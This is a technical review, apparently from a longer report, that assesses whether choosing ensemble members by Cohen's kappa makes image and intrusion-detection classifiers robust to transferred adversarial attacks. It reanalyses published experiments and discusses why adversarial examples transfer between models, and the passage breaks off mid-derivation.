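The kappa-error diagram, which Margineantu and Dietterich introduced in 1997, shows kappa and accuracy together. Each point is a pair of ensemble members, with the pair's kappa on the horizontal axis and the average error of the two models on the vertical axis. The ideal pair would be in the bottom left corner, with few errors and little agreement. But Kuncheva's minimum for kappa keeps accurate pairs from lying far to the left.

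The diagram therefore shows a trade-off that an average kappa hides. Bian and Chen (2019) point out in *When does Diversity Help Generalization in Classification Ensembles?* that an ensemble's diversity usually falls as its members become more accurate. Their review of earlier work found no consensus on how to measure diversity or on whether it predicts an ensemble's accuracy. Kuncheva and Whitaker varied the diversity of ensembles, found only a weak relationship with accuracy, and doubted that diversity measures are useful for building real classifiers. Other experiments found the opposite.

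Wu and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the adversarial defence, tested kappa as a way of choosing image classifiers. They formed all 1,013 possible ensembles from ten ImageNet models and kept the 555 whose average pairwise kappa was below the mean of 0.5. These had an average accuracy of 78.16%, slightly lower than the 78.72% for all 1,013 and about the same as the best single model's 78.25%. The 555 included the worst ensemble, at 61.39%, but not the best, at 80.77%. Of six diversity measures, only generalized diversity improved the average, and only to 78.77%.

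On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues saw no clear relationship between kappa and ensemble accuracy. In their earlier work on attacks, they found that the ensemble with the best kappa sometimes did no better than one picked at random. These experiments are a fairly coarse test, since keeping about half of the candidates doesn't show how the lowest-scoring ones perform. They also compare ensembles of different sizes, from two to ten members, and Wu and colleagues found comparisons more meaningful between ensembles of equal size.

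In *A Diversity-optimized Deep Ensemble Approach for Accurate Plant Leaf Disease Detection*, Medikonduru, Jin and Wu (2025) trained ten networks on about 80,000 photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, holding back 10% for testing. They ranked the candidate ensembles by several measures and reported the top ten for each. None of the ten ensembles ranked highest by kappa was more than 99.49% accurate, while the best ensembles in the study reached 99.80%, a difference of about 25 of the roughly 8,000 test photographs.

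| Ensemble | Accuracy of its members | Accuracy of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| First in the kappa ranking | 96.41%, 96.70%, 96.88% | 99.05% |
| Most accurate of kappa's top ten | 96.41%, 96.70%, 96.88%, 96.94%, 98.52% | 99.49% |
| First in the ranking by the study's new measure | 98.48%, 98.73%, 99.15% | 99.80% |

The individual accuracies explain most of this. The three networks in the ensemble with the lowest kappa were among the four weakest in the pool, and the most accurate network appears in none of the ten ensembles with the lowest kappa. All ten were more accurate than their own best member, by between 0.97 and 2.34 percentage points, but four were still less accurate than the best single network, which scored 99.15%. Lower agreement could not have made up for the weaker members, because even if the errors in the lowest-kappa ensemble had been completely independent, a majority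 vote would have been right on only about 99.67% of pictures (own calculation).

Across the candidates, kappa-based diversity had a correlation of −0.429 with ensemble accuracy, so ensembles that were more diverse by this measure tended to be less accurate. Medikonduru and colleagues describe the ten networks as comparable in accuracy, which the Georgia Tech procedure also requires. But a network with 96.41% accuracy has an error rate of 3.59%, more than four times the best network's 0.85%. A defender who wants kappa to reflect shared errors, and not just the number of errors, should match models by error rate.

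A defender may not need kappa for natural inputs. Calculating correctness kappa requires labelled test pictures, and anyone who has them can count each vote's mistakes directly. Ten models can form 1,013 voting groups of two or more, and a computer can quickly check them all using stored predictions. The case for kappa must therefore be that it predicts performance on inputs the defender can't test in advance, such as those an attacker has altered.

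### Which disagreements help a vote

Bian and Chen offer a way to separate helpful disagreement from harmful disagreement. For two classes, they write the error of an ensemble as

G = A − D

where G is the ensemble's error, A the average error of its members, and D a diversity term. With equal votes, D has a simple interpretation. When the ensemble is right, the share of members that are wrong adds to D, because the vote has corrected them. When the ensemble is wrong, the share of members that are right counts against D, because the vote has overruled them.

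The two ensembles with a pairwise kappa of 0.222 differ in this respect. In the one with 3% majority error, exactly one member is wrong on 210 of 1,000 inputs, and the vote corrects it every time. D is 210 × ⅓ / 1,000 = 0.07, so G = 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03. In the ensemble with 9% majority error, the members also disagree on 210 inputs, but the vote corrects one wrong member on only 120 of them and overrules the only correct member on the other 90. D is then (120 − 90) × ⅓ / 1,000 = 0.01, so G is 0.09.

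D has an obvious drawback for selecting models. It is the difference between the members' average error and the ensemble's error, so anyone who can calculate it already knows how accurate the ensemble is. Bian and Chen use D to study when greater diversity helps on new inputs. They conclude that more diversity reduces error effectively only within certain ranges and helps less elsewhere. This would help explain why experiments on different ensembles have conflicting results, and it gives little support to always choosing the models that agree least.

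Another approach, from Wu and colleagues, is to compute the diversity score on a sample of inputs that one particular member of the ensemble, the focal model, gets wrong. They compare only ensembles that contain the focal model and have the same number of members. The idea of a focal model came from their work on attacks, where the target model is sure to be wrong. They also use a clustering method, rather than the mean as a cut-off, to decide which ensembles to keep and which to discard.

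Wu and colleagues report a much clearer relationship between diversity and accuracy with this method, for ensembles of five on CIFAR-10 with one focal model. They also score example ensembles with a focal version of generalized diversity, on which lower values mean more diversity. On CIFAR-10, a four-member ensemble with a score of 0.04 was 97.15% accurate, while the ensemble of all ten models scored 0.70 and was 96.33% accurate. But a lower score did not always go with higher accuracy, since one example ensemble with a score of 0.13 was less accurate than another with 0.17.

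In an ensemble of three, the vote corrects a focal model's error only if both other members are right. If each of them is right on 70% of those inputs, the vote can be right on anywhere from 40% of them, if the two never err together, to 70%, if they err on the same inputs. The other members should therefore disagree with the focal model but agree with each other, whereas choosing models for low average kappa favours disagreement between every pair.

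Medikonduru and colleagues built their new measure, synergistic diversity, on this distinction. They take the inputs that the focal model gets wrong and add the rate at which the other members disagree with it to the kappa among those other members, so a higher kappa raises the score. On these inputs, a member counts as disagreeing with the focal model exactly when it is right. The combined score had a correlation of 0.549 with ensemble accuracy, compared with −0.429 for kappa-based diversity. So far the result comes from a single collection of leaf photographs, and part of the score directly measures how often the other members are right.

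## How ensembles chosen by kappa fared against transferred attacks

The remaining argument for kappa is that it predicts how well an ensemble will perform on inputs altered by an attacker. The main evidence comes from the three Georgia Tech papers of 2019 and 2020. Their ensembles defeated most attacks made for a single target model, but other networks also resisted most of these attacks on their own. The results do not show that a lower kappa made an ensemble more robust.

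### Choosing an ensemble step by step

For ImageNet, Wei and Liu protected MobileNet, a small and fast network, and added four ready-made networks: VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. Each ensemble had to contain MobileNet and at least two of the others, which left 11 possible ensembles. Wei and Liu computed kappa for each of the ten pairs of networks. The scores ranged from 0.238 for MobileNet and VGG-16 to 0.456 for VGG-16 and VGG-19, two versions of the same design.

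MobileNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 form three pairs, so their average pairwise kappa is (0.238 + 0.307 + 0.341) / 3 = 0.295. The table gives the scores of all 11 candidates, calculated for this report from the published pairwise values.

| Members besides MobileNet | Average pairwise kappa |
|---|---|
| VGG-16, ResNet-50 | 0.295 |
| VGG-16, Inception-v3 | 0.296 |
| VGG-19, ResNet-50 | 0.318 |
| VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 | 0.322 |
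| VGG-19, Inception-v3 | 0.323 |
| VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception-v3 | 0.324 |
| VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 | 0.332 |
| All four | 0.332 |
| VGG-19, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 | 0.334 |
| VGG-16, VGG-19 | 0.337 |
| ResNet-50, Inception-v3 | 0.357 |

The defender then discards the ensembles whose scores exceed a chosen threshold. Wei and colleagues kept three ensembles, which by the scores in the table have the lowest kappa for their size: MobileNet with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the same three with Inception-v3, and the whole pool. They described these as the three ensembles with the lowest kappa, but seven other candidates have lower scores than the whole pool, which is the lowest of its size only because it is the only possible ensemble of five.

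For each query, the system picks one of the remaining ensembles at random and compares its members' class probabilities using the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities. The distance is 0 if two models give identical probabilities and 2 if they put all their probability on different classes. If the predictions are close enough, the system outputs the label they support. Otherwise it flags the input as suspicious. The full system also sends filtered and rotated copies of the picture to each model.

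The procedure depends on the models in the pool having similar accuracy, but in one early pool they did not. Liu and colleagues' target model for CIFAR-10 was 94.5% accurate, while two small networks in their pool reached only 78% and 74.6%. The lowest-kappa ensemble of every size from three to eight members included the 74.6% network, so ranking by kappa favoured the weakest model. Wei and Liu left both small networks out of their 2020 pool.

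### What the scores measure

The formula that Wei and Liu print for kappa, which also appears in the paper by Wei and colleagues, seems to contain a mistake. Where Cohen's chance agreement multiplies the two models' shares of inputs in each class, the printed formula subtracts one share from the other:

Σᵢ (Nᵢ* / N − N*ᵢ / N)

Here Nᵢ* is the number of inputs that the first model puts in class i, N*ᵢ is the number that the second model puts there, and N is the total. Each model's shares add up to 1, so the sum is always 0 and "kappa" is just the share of inputs on which the two models agree. This may only be a misprint, but we can't tell from the formula which version of kappa the experiments used.

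The published scores are too low to be label kappas, or plain label agreement, over the full test sets. On CIFAR-10, the target was DenseNet, with 94.84% accuracy, and one of the other models was ResNet-20, with 91.84%. Even if the two never erred on the same picture, they would both be right on 86.7% of pictures and would agree at least that often. With ten equally common classes, their label kappa would be at least 0.85, but Wei and Liu report 0.382. On ImageNet, MobileNet and VGG-16, with accuracies of 69.5% and 68%, must both be right on at least 37.5% of pictures. Chance agreement over 1,000 classes is close to zero, so their label kappa would be at least about 0.37, but the reported value is 0.238.

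The kappas could be correctness kappas, as defined by the formula in the paper by Liu and colleagues. In that case, the score of 0.382 for DenseNet and ResNet-20, the lowest in the CIFAR-10 pool, would mean that both models were wrong on the same 2.8% or so of pictures (own calculation). DenseNet is wrong on 5.2% in total, so ResNet-20 would share more than half of its errors, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent.

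Wei and Liu also write that they measured kappa on "negative examples". Wu and colleagues describe these as usually coming from the combined errors of the whole pool. Either version of kappa could produce scores like the published ones on such a sample. Readers can check the ranking from the pairwise scores, but they can't tell how those scores relate to shared errors.

### Results on ImageNet

For each attack, Wei and Liu took the first 100 test pictures that the target model labelled correctly and altered them to fool that model alone. They used nine attacks on ImageNet and 11 on CIFAR-10, including the fast gradient sign method, two attacks that repeat it in smaller steps, and the Carlini-Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the model. Liu and colleagues had tested the same ImageNet models in 2019 with 12 attacks, also made to fool MobileNet.

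In the 2019 tests, MobileNet's average accuracy under attack was 3.4%, while the other four networks scored between 79.0% and 89.2% on their own. The "best kappa" ensemble scored 95.1%, and an ensemble chosen at random without using kappa scored 92.8%. A "random kappa" ensemble, picked at random from those that had passed the kappa selection, scored 89.3%, about the same as Inception-v3 alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a low kappa does not guarantee the best performance.

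The target's 3.4% is a poor baseline for judging the ensembles, since replacing MobileNet with any other network in the pool would have defeated most of the attacks. The other four networks all scored higher on the altered pictures than on the natural test set, where they scored between 67% and 73.5%. This is probably because the attack set contained only pictures that MobileNet had labelled correctly, which tend to be easier for other networks too. We would need the four networks' accuracy on the same 100 pictures before alteration to know how much the attacks harmed them.

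It is also unclear which ensembles produced the results. The 2019 and 2020 papers have eight ImageNet attacks in common. For each of the three ensembles, both papers report exactly the same figures on all eight, but they list different members:

| Name of the ensemble | Average success, 2019 and 2020 | Members besides MobileNet, 2019 | Kappa | Members besides MobileNet, 2020 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
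| Random | 92.8%, 92.3% | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 | 0.332 | VGG-16, Inception-v3 | 0.296 |
| Random kappa | 89.3%, 89.4% | All four | 0.332 | VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 | 0.322 |
| Best kappa | 95.1%, 94.3% | VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 | 0.322 | All four | 0.332 |

The averages differ slightly because the papers' other attacks differ. All the kappas come from the 2020 pairwise scores. At least one paper almost certainly lists the wrong ensemble members for its results, and the conclusion depends on which paper is wrong. If the 2019 list is correct, the ensemble with the lowest kappa of the three did best, although the other two have the same kappa to three decimal places and their results differ by 3.5 percentage points. If the 2020 list is correct, the ensemble with the highest kappa did best.

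The reported accuracies of the single networks are also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues give 67% for ResNet-50 and 73.5% for Inception-v3. One of Wei and Liu's tables gives 73% for ResNet-50 and 67% for Inception-v3, while another repeats the 2019 figures.

### Correct answers and flagged inputs

The ensembles' success rates count flagged inputs as well as correct answers. Wei and Liu publish the two rates separately for each attack, so it is possible to compare how often each ensemble answered correctly. The table uses the ensemble members listed in the 2020 paper, and the averages in its last column were calculated for this report.

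| Ensemble | Kappa | Natural inputs: correct | Natural inputs: flagged | Under attack: defence success | Under attack: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, random | 0.296 | 67.0% | 10.0% | 92.3% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet, random kappa | 0.322 | 69.0% | 6.5% | 89.4% | 84.7% |
| ImageNet, best kappa | 0.332 | 67.0% | 13.5% | 94.3% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10, best kappa | 0.430 | 94.1% | 1.9% | 87.1% | 81.7% |
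| CIFAR-10, random | 0.435 | 87.8% | 1.5% | 79.6% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, random kappa | 0.453 | 94.1% | 0.9% | 83.7% | 78.7% |

On ImageNet, the "best kappa" ensemble had the highest defence success only because it flagged the most pictures. It labelled slightly fewer altered pictures correctly than the other two ensembles. Inception-v3, the best single network, labelled 88.9% of them correctly on its own, but all three ensembles scored lower because they combined its vote with those of weaker networks.

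The "best kappa" ensemble labelled 67% of natural pictures correctly, compared with 69.5% for MobileNet, and flagged another 13.5%. Wei and Liu also count flagged pictures towards the ensemble's accuracy on natural inputs, which raises it to 80.5%, and they present this figure as evidence that ensembles improve accuracy. Flagging can be useful if a person is available to check the picture. But in a system that must act on every input, such as a car's camera, more than one natural picture in eight would produce an alarm instead of a label.

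### Results on CIFAR-10

Voting improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The five ResNets in the pool averaged between 64.0% and 68.2% accuracy under attacks made for DenseNet, while the three ensembles labelled 74.6% to 81.7% of pictures correctly. This improvement does not depend on flagged inputs.

It is less clear whether kappa contributed. The ensemble with the lowest kappa of the three did best, but the one with the highest kappa came second, ahead of the random ensemble. The differences in kappa are also small. All 26 possible ensembles that contain DenseNet and at least two other networks score between 0.408 and 0.456. If these are correctness kappas over the full 10,000 test pictures, the kappa of a single pair has a standard error of about 0.017 (own calculations), so the gap of 0.005 between the "best kappa" and "random" ensembles could easily be noise.

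The "random" ensembles are a weak control because their kappa is also fairly low. Of the ten CIFAR-10 ensembles with three networks besides the target, the random one has the third-lowest kappa. On ImageNet, the random ensemble listed in 2020 has the second-lowest kappa of the six with two other networks. A proper test would compare low-kappa ensembles with the high-kappa ones that the procedure rejects. Wei and Liu do this only in an illustration with a single picture of a horse, where the comparison ensemble happens to have the highest kappa of all 26. Under seven attacks, the low-kappa ensemble classified the picture as a horse six times and flagged it once, while the high-kappa ensemble classified it as a horse four times, flagged it twice, and classified it as a cat once.

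The random ensemble also did worse on natural CIFAR-10 pictures, where its combined rate of correct and flagged answers was 89.3%, compared with 96.0% for the "best kappa" ensemble. This gap of 6.8 percentage points is almost as large as the 7.5-point gap under attack. The two ensembles differ in only one member, ResNet-56 in one and ResNet-110 in the other, and those networks have nearly identical accuracies of 92.8% and 92.6%. Neither accuracy nor kappa explains why such a small change would lower the rate by almost seven points. The rule for combining the predictions may be responsible.

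Ranking the ensembles by their combined rate on natural inputs gives the same order as ranking them by defence success on both data sets. Ranking them by kappa, using the 2020 list of members, doesn't match that order on either data set. Six ensembles are too few to establish a pattern. But a defender can measure performance on natural inputs directly, so to be useful, kappa would need to predict robustness better than that performance does, and these tests give no sign that it does.

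### How far the attacks transferred

Wei and Liu also measured how often the CIFAR-10 attacks transferred from DenseNet to the other networks. They report average transfer rates of 12.7% to 16.0% for the five ResNets and 4.6% for the "best kappa" ensemble. The fast gradient sign method transferred best, at 35% to 44% for single networks and 23.5% for the ensemble.

These rates use a narrow definition of transfer. An untargeted attack counts as transferred only if the models give the same wrong label, and a targeted attack only if the second model gives the label the attacker wanted. Excluding other wrong labels makes a large difference for the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which alters a limited set of influential pixels. When this attack aimed for the class that DenseNet rated least likely, its transfer rate to ResNet-20 was 3%, but ResNet-20 labelled only 33% of the pictures correctly.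 Wei and Liu warn that low transferability does not mean that the models gave correct answers.

Transfer was common if it includes any wrong label. The ResNets are about 92% accurate on natural pictures, but their accuracy averaged about two thirds under attacks not aimed at them. The narrower definition is still useful for a system that flags inputs on which the models disagree.

The attacks were probably also weaker than those an attacker expecting an ensemble would use. For the fast gradient sign method, Wei and Liu chose small budgets of 0.0156 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0078 on ImageNet because these were enough to fool the target. Simple changes to the picture often undid the attacks. Rotating the altered ImageNet pictures by six degrees let MobileNet itself label 66.6% of them correctly. A combination of one filter and two rotations defeated 80.2% of the attacks without a second model.

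Adding filters and a rotation to the CIFAR-10 ensembles raised defence success to about 97% for the "best kappa" ensemble and about 93% for the random one (own calculation). The choice of models mattered less with these steps added. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that rotating the input picture for all the models lowered the "best kappa" ensemble's success from 95.1% to 94.1%. Keeping the original picture for the ensemble and adding a rotated copy as an extra input for the target model raised success to 97%.

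Wei and Liu compare the combined system with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to a model's training data. They report averages of 97.5% for their system and 61% for the strongest version of adversarial training. But these averages include two sets of pictures that belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, on which a defence that cannot flag inputs scores zero by definition. On the 11 attacks alone, adversarial training averaged 72%, while the combined system gave the correct label 87% of the time (own calculation). This lead is still considerable, but it is less than half the lead in the reported averages.

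### Scores based on one model's failures

Average pairwise kappa gives every pair the same weight, although the defender knows which member the attacker has fooled. In the ImageNet ensemble of five, six of the ten pairs exclude the target, and disagreement within those pairs can weaken the vote against the target.

Focal diversity matches the defender's problem more closely because it starts from one member's errors. More recent versions, such as the one in *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), take each member in turn as the focal model and average the resulting scores.

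Other versions address some of the problems with the kappa ranking. *Hierarchical Pruning of Deep Ensembles with Focal Diversity* (2023) compares only ensembles of the same size and gives more accurate members greater weight. *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness* (2023) extends the measure to models that locate objects in pictures and uses it to find ensembles whose members' errors have low correlation. *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) finds that focal diversity follows the ensembles' performance much more closely than Fleiss' kappa does on four sets of test questions.

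These scores still come from ordinary mistakes, on validation data or past queries. A defender with one target to protect does not need an average over every possible focal model. The defender could more directly craft adversarial examples against the target and measure how often the other members label them correctly together. But the defender would then have to assume something about which attacks to expect, which the kappa procedure was meant to avoid.

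### Attackers who know some or all of the models

So far, the attacker has known only the target model. Wei and Liu also tested better-informed attackers on CIFAR-10, using Carlini-Wagner attacks aimed at several models at once. The defence used ensembles of four models, without the filters and rotations. The attacker knew DenseNet and two of the five ResNets in the grey-box tests, and all six networks in the white-box tests.

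| What the attacker knows | How the defender chooses the ensemble | Defence success |
|---|---|---|
| The target only | Baseline test | 96.2% |
| The target and two other models | At random for each query | 84.2% |
| The target and two other models | Fixed | 60.5% |
| All the models | At random for each query | 0% |
| All the models | Fixed | 0% |

Choosing a new ensemble for each query helped against an attacker with partial knowledge. It gave no protection against one who knew the whole pool, because a single altered picture could fool every model in it. Since defence success includes flagged inputs, 0% means that the system flagged none of the altered pictures.

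Liu and colleagues conceded in 2019 that a fixed ensemble would fail against such an attacker, but they expected random selection to help and said that preliminary tests supported this. The 2020 results contradict that expectation, at least for a pool of six. Later work also examines attacks against randomly chosen ensembles.

Fooling every model did take the attacker more effort than the same attacks on DenseNet alone. The changes to the pictures were 29% to 64% larger by Wei and Liu's measure, and each picture took 1.1 to 2.4 times as long to craft (own calculation). For the L2 attack aimed at the most likely wrong class, crafting a picture took about 12 seconds instead of 6. The extra effort would hardly deter an attacker who needs only a few pictures.

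Wei and Liu suggest that a larger pool, regular additions to it and random filtering would make these attacks harder. They did not use kappa to choose the ensembles in these tests, but they expect that doing so would improve robustness if the attacker did not know about it. That remains a conjecture, and it could apply only to attackers with partial knowledge, because the choice of models makes no difference against an attacker who can already fool every model in the pool.

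### Voting on network traffic

A more recent study outside image recognition found that voting could make matters worse. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested models for network intrusion detection, which classify records of network traffic as normal or malicious. The data contained 6.3 million records, about 18% of them malicious. Alatawi used eight attack methods to alter malicious records so that one neural network would label them as normal, then tested the altered records on 14 other models. An attack counted as successful only if a model labelled a malicious record as normal.

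Alatawi built three ensembles from the nine models that had performed best on natural inputs. Attacks succeeded 60% of the time against the ensemble that took a majority vote, 55% against the one that averaged its members' probabilities, and 52% against the one that trained a further model to combine their outputs. The average for the 15 single models was 56%, so the ensembles were about as robust as a typical single model.

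Some of the ensembles' members did much better on their own. Recall figures imply an attack success rate of about 25% for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and about 32% for a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network (own calculations). The ensembles also had a lower balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on normal and malicious records. When the test data included the altered records, the ensembles averaged 87%, compared with 91% for LightGBM and 89% for the multilayer perceptron. As with Inception-v3 on ImageNet, the other members outvoted one that was right more often than they were.

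Success rates against the ensembles varied greatly between attacks. Projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed limit on perturbation size, succeeded 98% of the time, and the fast gradient sign method 95%. The rates were only 13% for the Jacobian-based saliency map attack and 9% for the L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but these two attacks also transferred poorly to single models. The ensembles offered almost no protection against the attacks that transferred well, which a defender would most want an ensemble to stop.

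Alatawi chose the members for their accuracy on natural inputs and did not measure their agreement, so this is not a test of kappa. Seven of the nine were decision trees or combinations of trees and may have shared many weaknesses. A group chosen for low kappa might have done better. The network used to craft the attacks was also one of the nine, much as every Georgia Tech ensemble includes the target. The attacks changed the numerical features of each record, and an attacker might not be able to produce real traffic with those features.

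Alatawi's most successful defence was an ensemble with little variety in its design. All its members were LightGBM models trained on both ordinary records and adversarial examples, and attacks against it succeeded 3% of the time on average. The adversarial examples used for training came from the same eight attack methods as those used for testing, so the ensemble may be less effective against other attacks.

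## Why models with different errors can be fooled by the same input

Two models can make entirely different mistakes on ordinary photographs and still respond in the same way to the small, deliberate changes an attacker makes. Ordinary photographs hardly ever contain such changes, so a model's mistakes on them don't show how it will respond to an attack. Choosing models by kappa is therefore based on a faulty assumption, that models which err on different natural inputs also have different weaknesses under attack.

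### A constructed example

Suppose three models each choose between two classes. A model's margin is its score in favour of the true class, so the model is right when its margin is positive. Each model has a private signal, an input feature that the other two ignore. On natural inputs, this signal gives an average margin of 1, with normal noise that has a standard deviation of 0.78 and is independent between models, so each model is wrong 10% of the time. All three models also give a weight of 0.01 to each of 1,000 shared features, which are zero on natural inputs.

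The models' errors on natural inputs are independent, so the correctness kappa of every pair is 0 and the majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of inputs. An attacker shifts each shared feature by 0.2 against the true class. Each shift lowers the margin by only 0.002 (0.01 × 0.2), but together they lower it by 2. The table shows what happens as the shift grows (own calculation).

| Shift of each shared feature | Average margin | Error of each model | Error of the majority vote | Kappa of every pair |
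|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 2.8% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 26% | 17% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 74% | 83% | 0 |
| 0.20 | −1 | 90% | 97.2% | 0 |

Voting improves accuracy while each model is right more than half the time, but lowers it once the models are usually wrong. At a shift of 0.2, the vote is wrong more often than any single model.

Kappa stays at 0 because it corrects for the models' error rates, which the attack has raised. Two models that each err on 90% of inputs would both be wrong on 81% by chance, and these two are both wrong on exactly that share. A defender who computed kappa on the attacked inputs alone would see no sign of the shared weakness. If half the sample were natural inputs and half attacked, kappa would be 0.64 (own calculation), and the weakness would be visible. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the attacker has created a set of inputs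 that are hard for every model.

The attacker needs to know only one of the models, because all three have the same gradient with respect to the shared features. Random noise would be almost harmless, because if each shared feature moved by 0.2 in a random direction, the changes would mostly cancel out and the margin would typically move by about 0.06.

Testing on natural inputs cannot reveal this weakness. Suppose each model instead gave its small weights to 1,000 features of its own. The models' outputs on natural inputs, and therefore kappa, would not change. But the same attack on one model would leave the other two unaffected, and the vote would be wrong on 17.2% of inputs instead of 97.2%. Even if the shared features were not exactly zero on natural inputs but varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, they would add noise of only about 0.03 to the margin, too little to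 change kappa noticeably (own calculations).

*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) makes the same point about diversity measures in general. Researchers defined and tested the classical measures on ordinary inputs, which they assumed were independent draws from one distribution. That assumption fails when an attacker chooses the inputs.

### Directions that fool several models

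The example shows only that models with a low kappa can share a weakness. It takes experiments to find out whether real networks do, but Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early reason to expect it. They argued that neural networks respond almost linearly to small changes in their input, and that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. A perturbation that lines up with one network's weights would then also line up with another's.

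If this is right, two networks fooled by the same example should often give it the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with examples made for a deep network. When a simple linear classifier was also wrong, it chose the deep network's wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is confident only about images close to a pattern it has learned, did so 54.3% of the time. Picking one of the nine wrong digits at random would produce a match 11% of the time, although the real chance level is probably higher because wrong answers tend to cluster on a few digits. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

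Later work has disputed the claim about linearity. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. The strict form of the explanation requires an image and its adversarial version to lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they did not, and that the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict form, but the attack only requires the network's loss to rise overall, which can happen even if the loss bends many times along the path.

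Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many adversarial directions two models share. Their method relies on the fact that an attacker who can change the input by more than the minimum needed does not have to follow the gradient exactly. If the allowed change is k times the size of the step needed along the gradient, a linear approximation gives up to k² directions, all at right angles to one another, that each raise the loss enough. An allowed change five times the size of that step therefore gives up to 25 directions.

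Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 directions that fooled the first of two fully connected networks on MNIST, and about 25 of them also fooled the second. Random combinations of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. With two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, only about two of 15 directions also fooled the second, although random combinations still fooled it 63% of the time. The L2 budget of 5 was generous, since it allows every pixel to change by 18% of its full range (own calculation).

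They also measured the distance from test images to each model's decision boundary, where its label changes. In the adversarial direction, one network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the gap between its boundary and another network's was only 0.32. On average, then, an attacker who goes about 20% further than the first boundary has gone far enough to cross the second. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap to 0.63, still well within the attacker's budget. Even in random directions, the gap was smaller than the distance to the boundary for most pairs of models, including pairs of different types. This is evidence against the idea that mixing architectures is enough to give models different weaknesses.

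The evidence on larger images is more limited. *PubDef* (2023) looked at whether many adversarial examples for the same CIFAR-10 image lie in a space of few dimensions, as they would if attacks on different models used the same few directions. It found some evidence that they do, but only for attacks made with robustly trained models.

Models also do not always share weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between linear and quadratic models. A defender might therefore be able to find models with separate weaknesses, but would have to look for them directly, because correctness kappa uses only whether each model is wrong on unperturbed inputs. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes a robust ensemble as one whose members have as little overlap as possible between the sets of perturbations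 that fool them on a given input.

### Fragile patterns in the data

Independently trained networks may share these directions because the directions are useful. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

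E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it remains useful after the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. It helps classify natural inputs, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so networks learn both robust and non-robust ones.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify real photographs. They took each training image, picked a new label, altered the image slightly so that a standard network gave it that label, and stored it under the new label. To a person, almost every picture in the resulting collection would look mislabelled. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

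| How they chose the new labels | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| At random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| By a fixed rule from the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned from the visible animal would do worse than guessing. If every dog in the collection is labelled "cat", for example, such a network would call real dogs cats. An accuracy of 43.7% on ten classes means the tiny perturbations contained patterns that also occur in real photographs.

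Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make a fixed-rule collection, then trained five other architectures on it. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the collection. Five architectures are a small sample, but the result supports the idea that adversarial examples transfer when models rely on similar fragile features. This is a problem for the kappa procedure, which admits only models with good accuracy on natural inputs. If the fragile features contribute to that accuracy, good models will tend to share them, even if they misclassify different photographs.

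Some of the objections limit the explanation but do not overturn it. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer, and found that a network could not learn to classify well from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes, and count his result as support for their account of transfer. Gabriel Goh showed that with random labels, a little information from robust features leaks into the training data and accounts for a small part of the accuracy. This leakage cannot explain the fixed-rule result, because there the robust features point to the wrong label.

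*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and non-robust features are not cleanly separate, because non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If so, it would be even harder to keep models from sharing non-robust features, since any model that learned the robust patterns would be partly vulnerable.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared attacks on the input with attacks on a network's internal representation, the numbers its layers compute. It found strong evidence that input attacks can transfer between image classifiers, but little or no evidence that attacks on internal representations do. The occasional exceptions were attacks on the first layer, where the networks may not yet have diverged much. Two networks can therefore differ greatly internally and still share a weakness at the input, where the attacker operates.

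### How much of an attack carries over

Shared features explain why attacks transfer at all, but not why some transfer much better than others. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, approach this through gradients. Call the model that the attacker uses the source, and the model that receives the finished example the receiver. In the kappa defence, the target model is the source and the other members are receivers. If the attacker takes a step of L2 length ε along the source's gradient, a linear approximation gives:

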